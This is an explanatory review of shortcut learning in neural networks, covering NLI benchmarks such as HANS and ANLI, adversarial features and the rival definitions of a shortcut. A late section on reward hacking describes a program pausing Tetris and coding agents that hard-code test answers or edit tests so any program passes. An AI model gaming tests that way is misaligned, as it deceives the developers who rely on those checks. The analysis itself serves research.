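MultiNLI's training set contains 2,158 pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can handle those by adding a second rule about negation while keeping the first.

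McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs with overlapping words. In half of the pairs, the first sentence implies the second. They named the dataset HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, which is also the horse's name. It covers three versions of the rule. In the broadest, the shared words can come in any order, as in the example above. In the second, they form an unbroken run. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not imply it. In the third, they form a complete clause. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept" but does not imply it.

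They tested BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, after training it further on MultiNLI. It scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS it scored between 95% and 99% when the overlap rule gave the correct answer, but 16%, 4% and 16% on the three versions when the rule was wrong. If BERT had merely been guessing because the sentences were too hard, it should have scored close to 50%. Scores this far below chance show that something was systematically leading it to the wrong answer.

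The sentences are odd enough that people also make mistakes on them. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded everyone who had failed simple control questions. But the workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they were not following the overlap rule.

BERT got almost everything in HANS right after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to its training data, and its MultiNLI score did not fall. To check whether it had just memorised the templates, they left some sentence types out of the extra data. BERT handled several of the missing types well. However, when the only passive sentences in the extra data were ones that did not imply the hypothesis, it scored 0% on passive sentences that did. It had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to label any pair with a passive premise "not entailment".

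### Balancing out "not"

McCoy and colleagues had to guess which rule BERT was using. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found a way to neutralise many cues at once, including ones they had not identified. Their task gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two further statements, called warrants, would make the reason support the claim. Here is one of their examples, slightly reworded:

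| | Original question | Mirrored question |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google's dominance does no harm | Google's dominance does harm |
| Reason | Anyone is free to avoid Google | Anyone is free to avoid Google |
| Correct warrant | Rival search engines do not send users to Google | Rival search engines all send users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Rival search engines all send users to Google | Rival search engines do not send users to Google |

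On the original questions, BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% that untrained people averaged. When BERT saw only the two warrants, its best score was 71%, so the warrants contained strong cues. The most useful single word was "not", which appeared in just one of the warrants in 64% of the questions. That warrant was correct 61% of the time.

Negating the claim makes the other warrant correct. A rule that uses only the warrants therefore picks the same one in both versions and is right exactly once. Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original questions and tested it on the originals and their negated versions together. Its accuracy averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

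The word "not" alone explains little of BERT's original score. In the test questions alone, it indicated the correct warrant only 52% of the time. Someone who relied on it where possible and guessed on the rest would also have scored about 52%. BERT must have combined several weaker cues, and Niven and Kao found some in common words such as "is" and "do". The mirrored questions cancelled these cues too.

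Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That seems right for BERT as they trained it, because any consistent use of the relation between claim and warrant should have raised its accuracy clearly above 50%. But the training set had only 1,210 examples, so the result is weak evidence about what BERT could have learned from more or better ones.

### Whether models ignore the premise

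As with the SAT, a model that can succeed without the premise may still use the premise when it has it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models do this. They chose SNLI questions that a model could answer without the premise, or by treating both sentences as a bag of words. They then changed the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that a different label became correct, much as one could rewrite the passage about Verrin's maps to contradict the obvious guess.

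In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks an ox in a green field, contradicts this. The edited premise, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara, entails it. A model that follows cues in the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction".

They tested RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 300 edited SNLI questions, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. It gave the new correct answer for 73% of them, so it was using the premise. But it scored 90% when a contradiction became an entailment and only 42% when a neutral pair became one. RoBERTa had scored 91% on ordinary SNLI questions, and the fall to 73% suggests that cues in the hypothesis still influenced its answers, unless the edited premises were harder. On 300 edited questions from a related task, it scored about 75%.

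Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, tried a method that takes less work on ten datasets. They replaced the premise with one from an unrelated pair, which almost always makes "neutral" the correct answer, and counted how often a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" changed its answer. How much models relied on part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. Surprisingly, when GPT-3 received more worked examples in its prompt, its test accuracy rose but it changed its answer less often after the premise was replaced.

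These findings are compatible with HANS, because a model has to use both the premise and the hypothesis to notice that their words overlap. Showing that a model uses all of its input therefore rules out some shortcuts but not others.

### Questions written to fool a model

Gururangan and colleagues warned that the simplest remedy, deleting the questions that a hypothesis-only model gets right, could create new cues. If one removes every contradiction containing "no", most of the remaining sentences with "no" will be neutral or entailments, so "no" becomes a cue for those labels instead.

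Yixin Nie and colleagues took another approach in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the dataset ANLI. Over three rounds, they asked people to write hypotheses that a strong model would get wrong. If the model can already use a cue such as "nobody" to find the answer, that cue won't fool it, so the writer has to try something else.

This reduced the artefacts but did not eliminate them. The table shows how RoBERTa did on each round after training only on ANLI. Chance accuracy is about 33%.

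| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 71.3% | 43.3% | 43.0% |
| Hypothesis only | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% |

In the second and third rounds, RoBERTa scored barely higher with the premise than with the hypothesis alone. *Adversarial NLI* considers two explanations, poor training data or very difficult test questions. The same training data brought RoBERTa to about 86% on MultiNLI, which suggests that the questions were difficult. But the hypothesis-only scores are well above chance. Most of RoBERTa's success in those two rounds came from the hypotheses, so the dataset had removed its other ways of succeeding more thoroughly than its shortcuts.

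### Large models with the nouns removed

Large language models learn from web text that may include the test questions, so when a model correctly answers a question with words missing, it could be using memory rather than a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate these two explanations by removing whole classes of words from the questions they gave to eight large models. Without nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a", which gives a reader little basis for judging whether there are animals outdoors.

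They also had 368 new questions, based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, 168 in MultiNLI's style and 148 under instructions to avoid its known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 questions paired sentences from different versions of the same article. Fourteen volunteers labelled the questions without knowing the intended answers, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those on which everyone agreed with the intended label.

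The table gives the retained share without nouns.

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | New, MultiNLI style | New, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
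| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

Some of these shares needed correcting. When the nouns were removed from the MultiNLI questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, and its uncorrected accuracy would imply a retained share of 22%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed any constant preference for one label by subtracting each answer's average score before picking the highest. They could not do this for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, so those models' shares may be too low.

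If memory explains the high shares on MultiNLI, models should do better on damaged questions whose text they saw in training. The pretraining data of the OLMo models are public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a closely related version of the data for the premises. They made 80 comparisons between questions whose premises they found and questions whose premises they did not. Only seven showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and the average difference was close to zero. They found over 70% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds and 21% of those from MultiNLI, although the models did much worse on damaged ANLI questions.

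The new questions are stronger evidence because no model could have memorised them. All eight models still retained more on the questions in MultiNLI's style than on those without cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never". This reversed the order for all seven models they tested this way, which retained 42% to 59% on the MultiNLI-style questions and 62% to 74% on the others. So the advantage came from the small words that carry the cues.

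The comparison is imperfect because the hypotheses without cues were longer, most questions had a label from only one volunteer, and the difference without nouns was only four points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The experiment also doesn't show where the models learned the cues. They may have learned them from MultiNLI's training examples on the web, which would be a kind of exposure to the benchmark even if they had memorized none of the test questions.

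Another result fits less well with the idea that ANLI has fewer cues. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the premise, three of the six models for which they report results retained more of their above-chance performance on ANLI than on MultiNLI. GPT-4o, for example, retained 37% on ANLI and 26% on MultiNLI. Many of ANLI's premises come from Wikipedia, so the models may have learned in training whether some of the hypotheses are true. Such knowledge does seem to matter on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions in which they found no useful cues in the wording. Without the evidence passages, five models retained between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance.

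Size made little difference to the retained shares. The two OLMo models offer the fairest comparison because they learned from the same data. The larger one scored about ten points higher on intact ANLI questions, but without nouns it retained only two points more on MultiNLI and five more on ANLI. A larger model can probably get more out of a complete sentence, but it cannot recover information that has been removed, and the smaller model can already use a cue as simple as "not".

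Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. The other seven retained about 1.6 to 5 times as much on MultiNLI as on ANLI. This isn't enough evidence to credit reasoning for the difference. Grok 4.7 answered only 400 questions per task, so its MultiNLI share could easily be ten points off, and it may differ from the other models in other ways. On the new questions, its share was higher when cues were present, as it was for the other models.

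When given the full text of the new questions without cues, all eight models scored at least 93%. They can evidently draw these inferences, even though they can also use shortcuts when part of the text is missing.

### A car wash 50 metres away

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

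Li and colleagues asked seven models similar questions, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared the results with questions about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is close. In both cases, the preference for walking fell with distance along curves of much the same shape. The need to bring the car should have made distance irrelevant, but it only lowered the whole curve. Six of the seven models preferred walking for short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

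The seventh model answered "drive" at every distance, but its preference still varied with distance in the same way. It was less likely to recommend walking, even for coffee ten metres away, so its correct answers are poor evidence that it understood why the car mattered.

To tell these cases apart, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, removes the need for a vehicle. The ten models they tested missed the constraint 0% to 20% of the time when it applied. When it no longer applied, the models still chose the option it would have required 12% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a constraint that was present, but acted on an absent one in 18% of trials. A model that always answered "drive" would get full marks on a test containing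 only questions like the original one about the car wash.

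## One name for many failures: the 2020 definition and the disputes over it

By 2020, researchers had described similar failures under several names. Image researchers wrote about dataset bias, language researchers about annotation artefacts, and others about the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues argued that these were symptoms of one underlying problem, which they called shortcut learning. Their paper's only new results come from the small experiment with stars and moons. Otherwise, it offers a definition and the claim that many failures fit it, and later researchers have disputed both.

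### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues start with every decision rule that a classifier could follow and narrow them down in three steps:

1. All possible rules. Most are useless, such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel, since the moons contain white pixels too.
2. Rules that fit the training data. Some of these work only there, because they depend on peculiarities of the training examples. Researchers call this overfitting.
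3. Rules that also pass a same-distribution test. These include shortcuts.
4. The intended solution, which passes changed-distribution tests as well.

Each set lies inside the one before it. Here are four rules for the invented photographs of cows and other animals, with the share that each gets right:

| Rule | Training photographs | New photographs, same source | Backgrounds swapped | Kind of rule |
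|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "cow" | 50% | 50% | 50% | Not a solution |
| Look up the stored answer, and guess if the photograph is new | 100% | 50% | 50% | Overfitting |
| Look for grass | 95% | 95% | 5% | Shortcut |
| Go by the animal's outline | 90% | 90% | 90% | Intended |

Overfitting is easier to detect and fix than shortcut learning. Testing a model on new photographs from the same distribution reveals whether it has memorized its training answers, and training on more photographs usually helps. Neither addresses a model's reliance on the grass, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that even datasets many times larger contain systematic patterns of this kind.

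The scheme is harder to apply to real data, because the intended rule may make mistakes and someone has to choose how many it can make and still count as a solution. The outline rule gets only 90% of the training photographs right, so if "fitting the training data" means getting at least 95% right, the intended solution lies outside the set that is supposed to contain it. The stars and moons avoid this problem because shape classifies every image correctly.

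### An opportunity and a learner that takes it

According to Geirhos and colleagues, one of the two ingredients of a shortcut is an opportunity in the data, meaning some way to get the right answers without the intended rule. Many opportunities occur naturally rather than through careless data collection. Cows do stand on grass, for example. Networks have labelled green hills with no animals on them as a herd of grazing sheep. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but missing surroundings impair them much less than they impair networks.

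Shortcut learning also depends on how the learner combines features. A classifier only has to tell categories apart, so it doesn't need to learn what a whole cat looks like. The network that classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant mistakenly treated texture, a real attribute of animals, as if it defined them. In extreme cases, a network's decision depends only on a single pixel. Similarly, animals that have learned that a flash of light predicts food may fail to learn that a second signal predicts it equally well.

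A learner is sometimes right to ignore evidence. For example, a network that recognises stars should ignore where they appear in an image. We can therefore tell that a learner has combined features badly only by comparing the rule it learned with the intended one.

Networks that take shortcuts still generalise. Some confidently label an abstract pattern of curves and lines "guitar", although they have never seen anything like it. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as generalising in an unintended direction. What the network has learned carries over to new images, but not to the ones people had in mind.

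### What the name covered

In computer vision, Geirhos and colleagues applied the name to the failures with backgrounds and textures, and to networks that change their answers when someone shifts a picture by a few pixels, rotates the object or adds a little noise. In language processing, their main example was BERT's use of cue words. In reinforcement learning, where a program acts and receives rewards, they cited a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing.

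The 2020 definition also covered some unfair decisions. Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from earlier hiring decisions and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as attendance at a women's college.

The hiring tool is a doubtful example of shortcut learning. A photograph of a cow on a beach is still labelled "cow", so it is evidence against the grass rule. But if recruiters had rejected able women, the training data would include those rejections as correct answers, and a fair rule would score worse for disagreeing with them. The main fault would then be in the labels, and a tool that predicted them without any shortcut would still be unfair. Geirhos and colleagues do say that only some fairness problems come from shortcuts.

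"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" extends the idea to people with the story of Alice, who understands history, and Bob, who learns it by rote. It points out that Bob is unlikely to change his methods while he keeps getting good grades. It suggests that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems, biological and artificial.

Bob does not fit the 2020 definition very well, though. He passes because the exam repeats the chapter he memorised, and a rule that works only on material the learner has already seen is overfitting. He is more like a model tested on its own training examples than a classifier that relies on grass. A student who picks the longest option on a multiple-choice test is a closer parallel to shortcut learning.

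### Who decides what is intended?

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give an example where the expectations are less clear. An ImageNet photograph labelled "tench", a kind of fish, shows a person proudly holding one up. ImageNet has categories for "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but none for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, though the photographer might well consider the person relevant too.

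Two developers can also use the same data for opposite purposes, one to detect cows and the other to detect pastures. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* about water birds and land birds, which developers might want to classify by habitat.

Whether something counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the classifier's purpose, just as the validity of SAT scores depends on what they are used for. This does not make the label arbitrary, because once developers have written down what a classifier must handle, anyone can measure whether it does. But a developer who states the purpose only after seeing the results can call any failure a shortcut, or excuse it as something the classifier was never meant to handle.

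When no one has stated how a task should be done, the way people do it often serves as the standard. Geirhos and colleagues use this standard when they object that a rule based only on texture does not recognize objects the way human vision does. But they note that in medicine, developers may want a system that does better than people. Bell and Wang add that visual perception varies between societies, and that psychologists have mostly studied people in rich Western ones, so there may not be a single human way to copy.

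The everyday meaning of "shortcut" causes further confusion. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the word for efficient methods in arithmetic, such as working out 98 × 14 as 100 × 14 minus 2 × 14. This method always gives the right answer, so it is not a shortcut in the sense used here. They also report a pattern closer to that sense, in which language models judged that such methods suited nearly every problem, including ones built so that none applied. Over-using estimation on those problems lowered accuracy by up to 12%.

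### Real patterns that people cannot see

Another objection, which comes from work on adversarial examples, is that some of the features researchers call shortcuts are not mistakes. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The change to a photograph can be too small for people to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often alter patterns that really do predict the right answer. Many researchers had previously treated the failures as glitches, caused by too little training data or by the mathematics of inputs with thousands of dimensions.

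They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. With two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, they distinguish:

- a useful feature, for which the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero
- a robustly useful feature, for which the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each input

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. This can happen when a feature is spread thinly over a whole image. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. In pictures of cats each value is on average 0.01 above some midpoint, in pictures of dogs it is 0.01 below, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. A single value is almost useless. But averaging all 3,072 reduces the random variation to about 0.0045, so the average falls on the correct side of the midpoint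 about 99% of the time. If an adversary lowers every value in the cat pictures by 0.02, which people would hardly notice, the average is on the wrong side about 99% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

To find out whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network. They then altered each training photograph very slightly so that this network would give a chosen wrong answer, and relabelled the photograph with that answer. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

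In one version, the wrong answers were random. In the other, every image in a category had the same wrong answer, so all the dogs might be labelled cats. The table shows accuracy on normal photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and from a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
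| Altered, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. A network that learned from what people can see would have learned to call dogs cats and scored close to zero on normal photographs. The new network kept about 40% of the normal network's accuracy above the 10% chance level on CIFAR-10. It must have learned patterns that people cannot see, although the visible ones also predicted the training labels.

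A short debate followed in the online journal *Distill*. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that were "just bugs". These examples did not fool other networks, and a new network could not learn anything useful from them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never ruled out such bugs and had claimed only that useful features cause some adversarial examples, so fixing the bugs would not remove the problem.

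Eric Wallace suggested that the first network's knowledge had leaked into the second through the labels. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed, but said that this supported their position, because the labels could pass on useful patterns only if the first network had learned some. For example, a moderately accurate network might label green pictures "frog", and a second network trained on those labels would learn to associate green with frogs. That would help it on normal photographs only if green really did predict frogs.

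Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help under several training methods, not only when a network learns from labels. They made sets of images containing either robust or non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways. Three of these methods, such as learning to restore noisy images, used no labels. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned.

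Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of training. They compared three methods on a set of small ImageNet pictures, measuring accuracy as a percentage of what the same method achieved with normal images. With non-robust features, training with labels reached 64.5%, learning to restore noisy images reached 14.1%, and learning to match altered copies of the same picture reached 7.4%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0%, 86.1% and 77.5%, in the same order.

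That conclusion depends on accepting their standard. They extracted the non-robust features from networks trained with labels, so it isn't surprising that these features suited such training best. A pattern can also predict the label well even if training without labels gives a network nothing to gain by learning it.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, proposed that some of these features may be artefacts, a third category besides real patterns and noise. An artefact in this sense is a systematic by-product of how an instrument processes what it measures, not a trace that people leave when they make a dataset. For example, the Doppler effect makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself does not change. Someone unaware of the effect will draw the wrong conclusion, but weather forecasters use it to measure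 speed. Deciding whether to rely on an artefact therefore requires knowing where it comes from.

Buckner links this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", so the evidence cannot explain why people expect emeralds to be green after that date. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that evolution has given people preferences for features that tend to predict well. Networks lack that history and may pick out other features. Some of these could be valuable in subjects such as protein folding, where patterns that people find natural have had limited success.

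A real pattern can still be a shortcut: grass really does predict cows. The slightly raised brightness in the invented cat pictures also fits the working definition, because a change that leaves the picture looking the same to people reverses the answer. Ilyas and colleagues would add that people chose what counts as "the same", which is why they describe adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon. The argument over whether the features are real therefore leads back to the earlier one over who decides what is intended.

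### Rival definitions

Bell and Wang studied how machine learning researchers use the related term "spurious correlation". In statistics, the term usually means a correlation without a causal link, which arises by chance or because a third factor affects both variables. Bell and Wang classified 287 machine learning papers by the reasons given for objecting to a correlation, and some papers gave more than one.

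| What is wrong with the correlation | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold in new data | 126 (44%) |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| It may cause harm | 80 (28%) |
| A person would not use it | 53 (18%) |
| It is not causal | 12 (4%) |

The counts depend partly on judgement, because many papers never define the term and Bell and Wang had to infer its meaning from the stated motives. But it is clear that few researchers use the statistical definition. They may seldom notice the disagreement because the favourite examples are bad in all the ways researchers have in mind. A metal token on an X-ray is irrelevant to pneumonia, differs between hospitals, would not interest a doctor looking for disease, and could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

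Formal definitions also differ. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* lists three definitions of a shortcut from earlier work: a feature that fails when conditions change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that adversarial changes can easily disrupt.

If the causal definition required a feature to cause the label, it would count some valid medical evidence as a shortcut. Doctors are trained to look for cloudy patches in an X-ray as evidence of pneumonia, but the pneumonia causes the patches. The definition is more sensible if it allows causation in either direction and excludes only correlations that come from chance or a third factor.

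Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it links the answer to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A model takes a shortcut, in their terms, when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Under this definition, a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model does not use. The definition also covers attacks in which someone plants a small coloured patch in the training images so that the patch later triggers a chosen answer.

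They also separate correlations that exist in the world from those that come from collecting the data badly. Water birds really do live near water, so that correlation would remain even with better sampling. If only the photographs of water birds carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would be an accident of the collection, and better sampling would remove it. The definition is weak because it takes the list of relevant features as given, and people disagree about what belongs on that list.

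*Deciphering Shortcut Learning* proposes its own definition, published in May 2026, which compares two features. Take background and type of animal. One set of pairs consists of photographs with different backgrounds but the same type of animal, and the other of photographs with the same background but different types. For each set, one calculates how often the model gives both photographs the same answer, minus how often they have the same correct answer. The shortcut bias towards the background is half the difference between the two results:

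shortcut bias = (result for same background − result for different backgrounds) ÷ 2

In the first set, the correct answers always match, but the grass rule never gives matching answers because the backgrounds differ, so the result is 0 − 1 = −1. In the second set, the correct answers always differ, but the rule always gives matching answers because the backgrounds match, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is (1 − (−1)) ÷ 2 = 1, the maximum. A rule that never makes a mistake has a bias of 0.

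This is exact, but it also counts ordinary errors as shortcuts. The outline rule is right 90% of the time whatever the background. It gives the same answer for two animals of the same type 82% of the time, when it is right about both or wrong about both, and for two animals of different types 18% of the time. The results are −0.18 and 0.18, so the rule has a bias of 0.18 towards a background it never uses. A rule that always answers "cow" has a bias of 0.5. One of the paper's theorems is that a shortcut feature must exist whenever a model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and these examples suggest why. A fairer measure would subtract the bias of an equally accurate rule that ignores the background.

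### Whether every telltale word is spurious

In language, a feature may be a single word, and researchers have disagreed about whether any single word should help to predict an answer. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argued that none should in tests of language understanding. Film reviews containing "amazing" are usually positive, but the word can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader goes by how the words combine. In a good test with two equally common answers, each answer would therefore be equally likely given any one word.

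They also showed why larger datasets make the problem more visible. Suppose people writing examples discard a negative sentence containing "amazing" with probability *r* and start again. The share of sentences with "amazing" that are positive is then 1 ÷ (2 − *r*), or 55.6% if *r* is 0.2. With 100 such sentences, the departure from 50% is about one standard error, which could easily be chance. With 2,500, it is more than five standard errors. Collecting more sentences in the same way doesn't reduce the imbalance, and it gives a model more opportunity to learn it.

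Gardner and colleagues found many such imbalances in SNLI, even for words as ordinary as "for" and "near". To test whether a model had learned them, they gave it single words on their own. The model gave the matching label a higher probability for strongly linked words than for weakly linked ones. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction.

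Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this treats very different words alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review in "the pizza was amazing". Only the link with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, because changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint.

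Nor does removing the correlation make a word irrelevant. Take a dataset with equal numbers of these four sentences:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious. | Positive |
| The pizza wasn't delicious. | Negative |
| The pizza was disappointing. | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing. | Positive |

If every word appeared equally often in positive and negative sentences, no single word would predict the sentiment. Yet changing "was" to "wasn't", or "delicious" to "disappointing", would still always reverse it. Eisenstein shows that this balance is very unlikely in real text, so almost every word will carry some information about the sentiment. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are dangerous.

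*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a related distinction between words that have no effect on the answer and words, such as "not", that affect it but don't determine it on their own. It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. A model that ignored "not" would be worse at natural language inference, even though "not" was one of the best-known cues in SNLI.

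Researchers can test for both kinds of mistake. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter and check that the answer stays the same, and sensitivity tests, which make a small change that should reverse the answer. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" is an invariance test, and adding "not" is a sensitivity test.

Gardner and Eisenstein disagree less than they appear to. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews, but they object to crediting a model with understanding because it has learned the word. A correlation can be harmless in a product even if it makes a test of ability misleading.

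### Moonlight and tides

An example from Bell and Wang shows how the definitions differ. The moon affects both the size of the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could use the brightness to predict whether tides will be large or small. Tides are largest around the full and new moon, when clear nights are the brightest and darkest of the month. The light does not cause the tides, but the pattern has lasted for as long as there have been tides and a moon.

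| Definition of a shortcut | Is the moonlight rule a shortcut? |
|---|---|
| It fails under changed conditions | Not in another year, but yes beside new street lights |
| Its link to the answer is not causal | Yes, because the moon causes both |
| Adversarial changes easily disrupt it | Probably not, because it takes a noticeable change in the light |
| The model uses a feature irrelevant to the task (Steinmann and colleagues) | Only if the developers wanted forecasts from other evidence |
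| The model has a bias towards the feature (*Deciphering Shortcut Learning*) | Yes, with the maximum bias, if even a few nights break the pattern |

If no night broke the pattern, the bias would be undefined under the last definition, because there would be no pairs of nights on which light and tide disagreed. If one night in a thousand broke it, the bias would be 1, the same as for a classifier that looks for grass.

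The causal definition seems too strict here. Someone who needs tide forecasts for an unlit beach loses little by using moonlight, whatever its causal status. The definition by failure can't be applied until somebody says which changes matter, but a forecaster can at least check for street lights, while people may never agree on what is "relevant". The causal definition is still useful for raising suspicion, because a correlation that depends on a third factor is a good place to look for changes that would break it.

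### Pausing Tetris

Researchers usually call the Tetris program's behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Pausing the game also meets the working definition of a shortcut, because it prevents defeat in any game with a pause button, but if the button is disabled, the program loses while a competent player carries on.

The scores are wrong for different reasons, however. In the cow example, every label is correct, and the grass rule scores well only because few photographs contradict it. Adding more such photographs would lower its score. In Tetris, the reward itself is wrong, because pausing avoids the penalty for losing even though nobody is playing. Training on more games would not help, because pausing works in all of them. The designers have to change the reward or remove the pause button.

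A program that acts can also change its own situation, and it may come across a loophole that appeared in no earlier example. A classifier can exploit only the correlations in its examples, and its answers do not change which photographs it sees or how anyone marks them.

Reinforcement learning has ordinary shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues mention robots that learn in a simulation and do badly in the real world because they have adapted to details of the simulation. Varying the colours, textures and lighting during training helps a lot, just as varied backgrounds should help a cow classifier, but it would not stop a program from pausing Tetris to avoid losing.

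Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, have produced newer cases in 2025 and 2026. Developers often judge their work by automatic tests, and some agents have passed the tests without doing the task. For example, an agent that is asked to write a program that sorts lists, and can see three tests, might write a program that recognises those three lists and returns the expected answers, or it might edit the tests so that any program passes.

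The program with three stored answers would fail on a fourth list of the same kind, so it counts as overfitting in the scheme of nested sets, and some hidden tests would expose it. Editing the tests doesn't depend on which lists are used. It works wherever the agent can access the tests, so the remedy is to block that access. Neither trick shows that the agent could not have written a proper sorting program, whereas a classifier that scores 5% when the backgrounds change has clearly not learned to classify by shape.

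A shortcut in one system can still become a loophole for another. Suppose a model that grades essays has learned that longer ones are usually better. This shortcut may do little damage while people write the essays. But if developers use the grader to reward a second model, that model can raise its reward by padding its essays. Padding weakens the correlation between length and quality, so the grader becomes less accurate.

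Exams have the same boundary, between test-wiseness and cheating. Both can raise a student's score without the ability the exam is meant to measure. A teacher who finds that students are picking the longest option can rewrite the questions, but that will not stop a student who has access to the mark sheet.

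## Why neural networks learn shortcuts: theory and experiments from 2018

Training favours the grass rule over the outline rule because the grass rule makes fewer errors. Accuracy doesn't explain why the network that sorted stars from moons used location, since shape was just as accurate. Networks sometimes even rely on a feature that is less accurate than another in the same data. Researchers have several explanations for these choices but disagree about which part of training is responsible.

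Geirhos and colleagues list four influences on which rules a network learns most readily:

- Architecture, meaning how the network's units are arranged and connected. Convolutions, for example, make location harder to use.
- Training data. The repainted version of ImageNet, for instance, made a network rely more on shape.
- The loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, gives a network little reason to go on learning once it has a simple rule that works.
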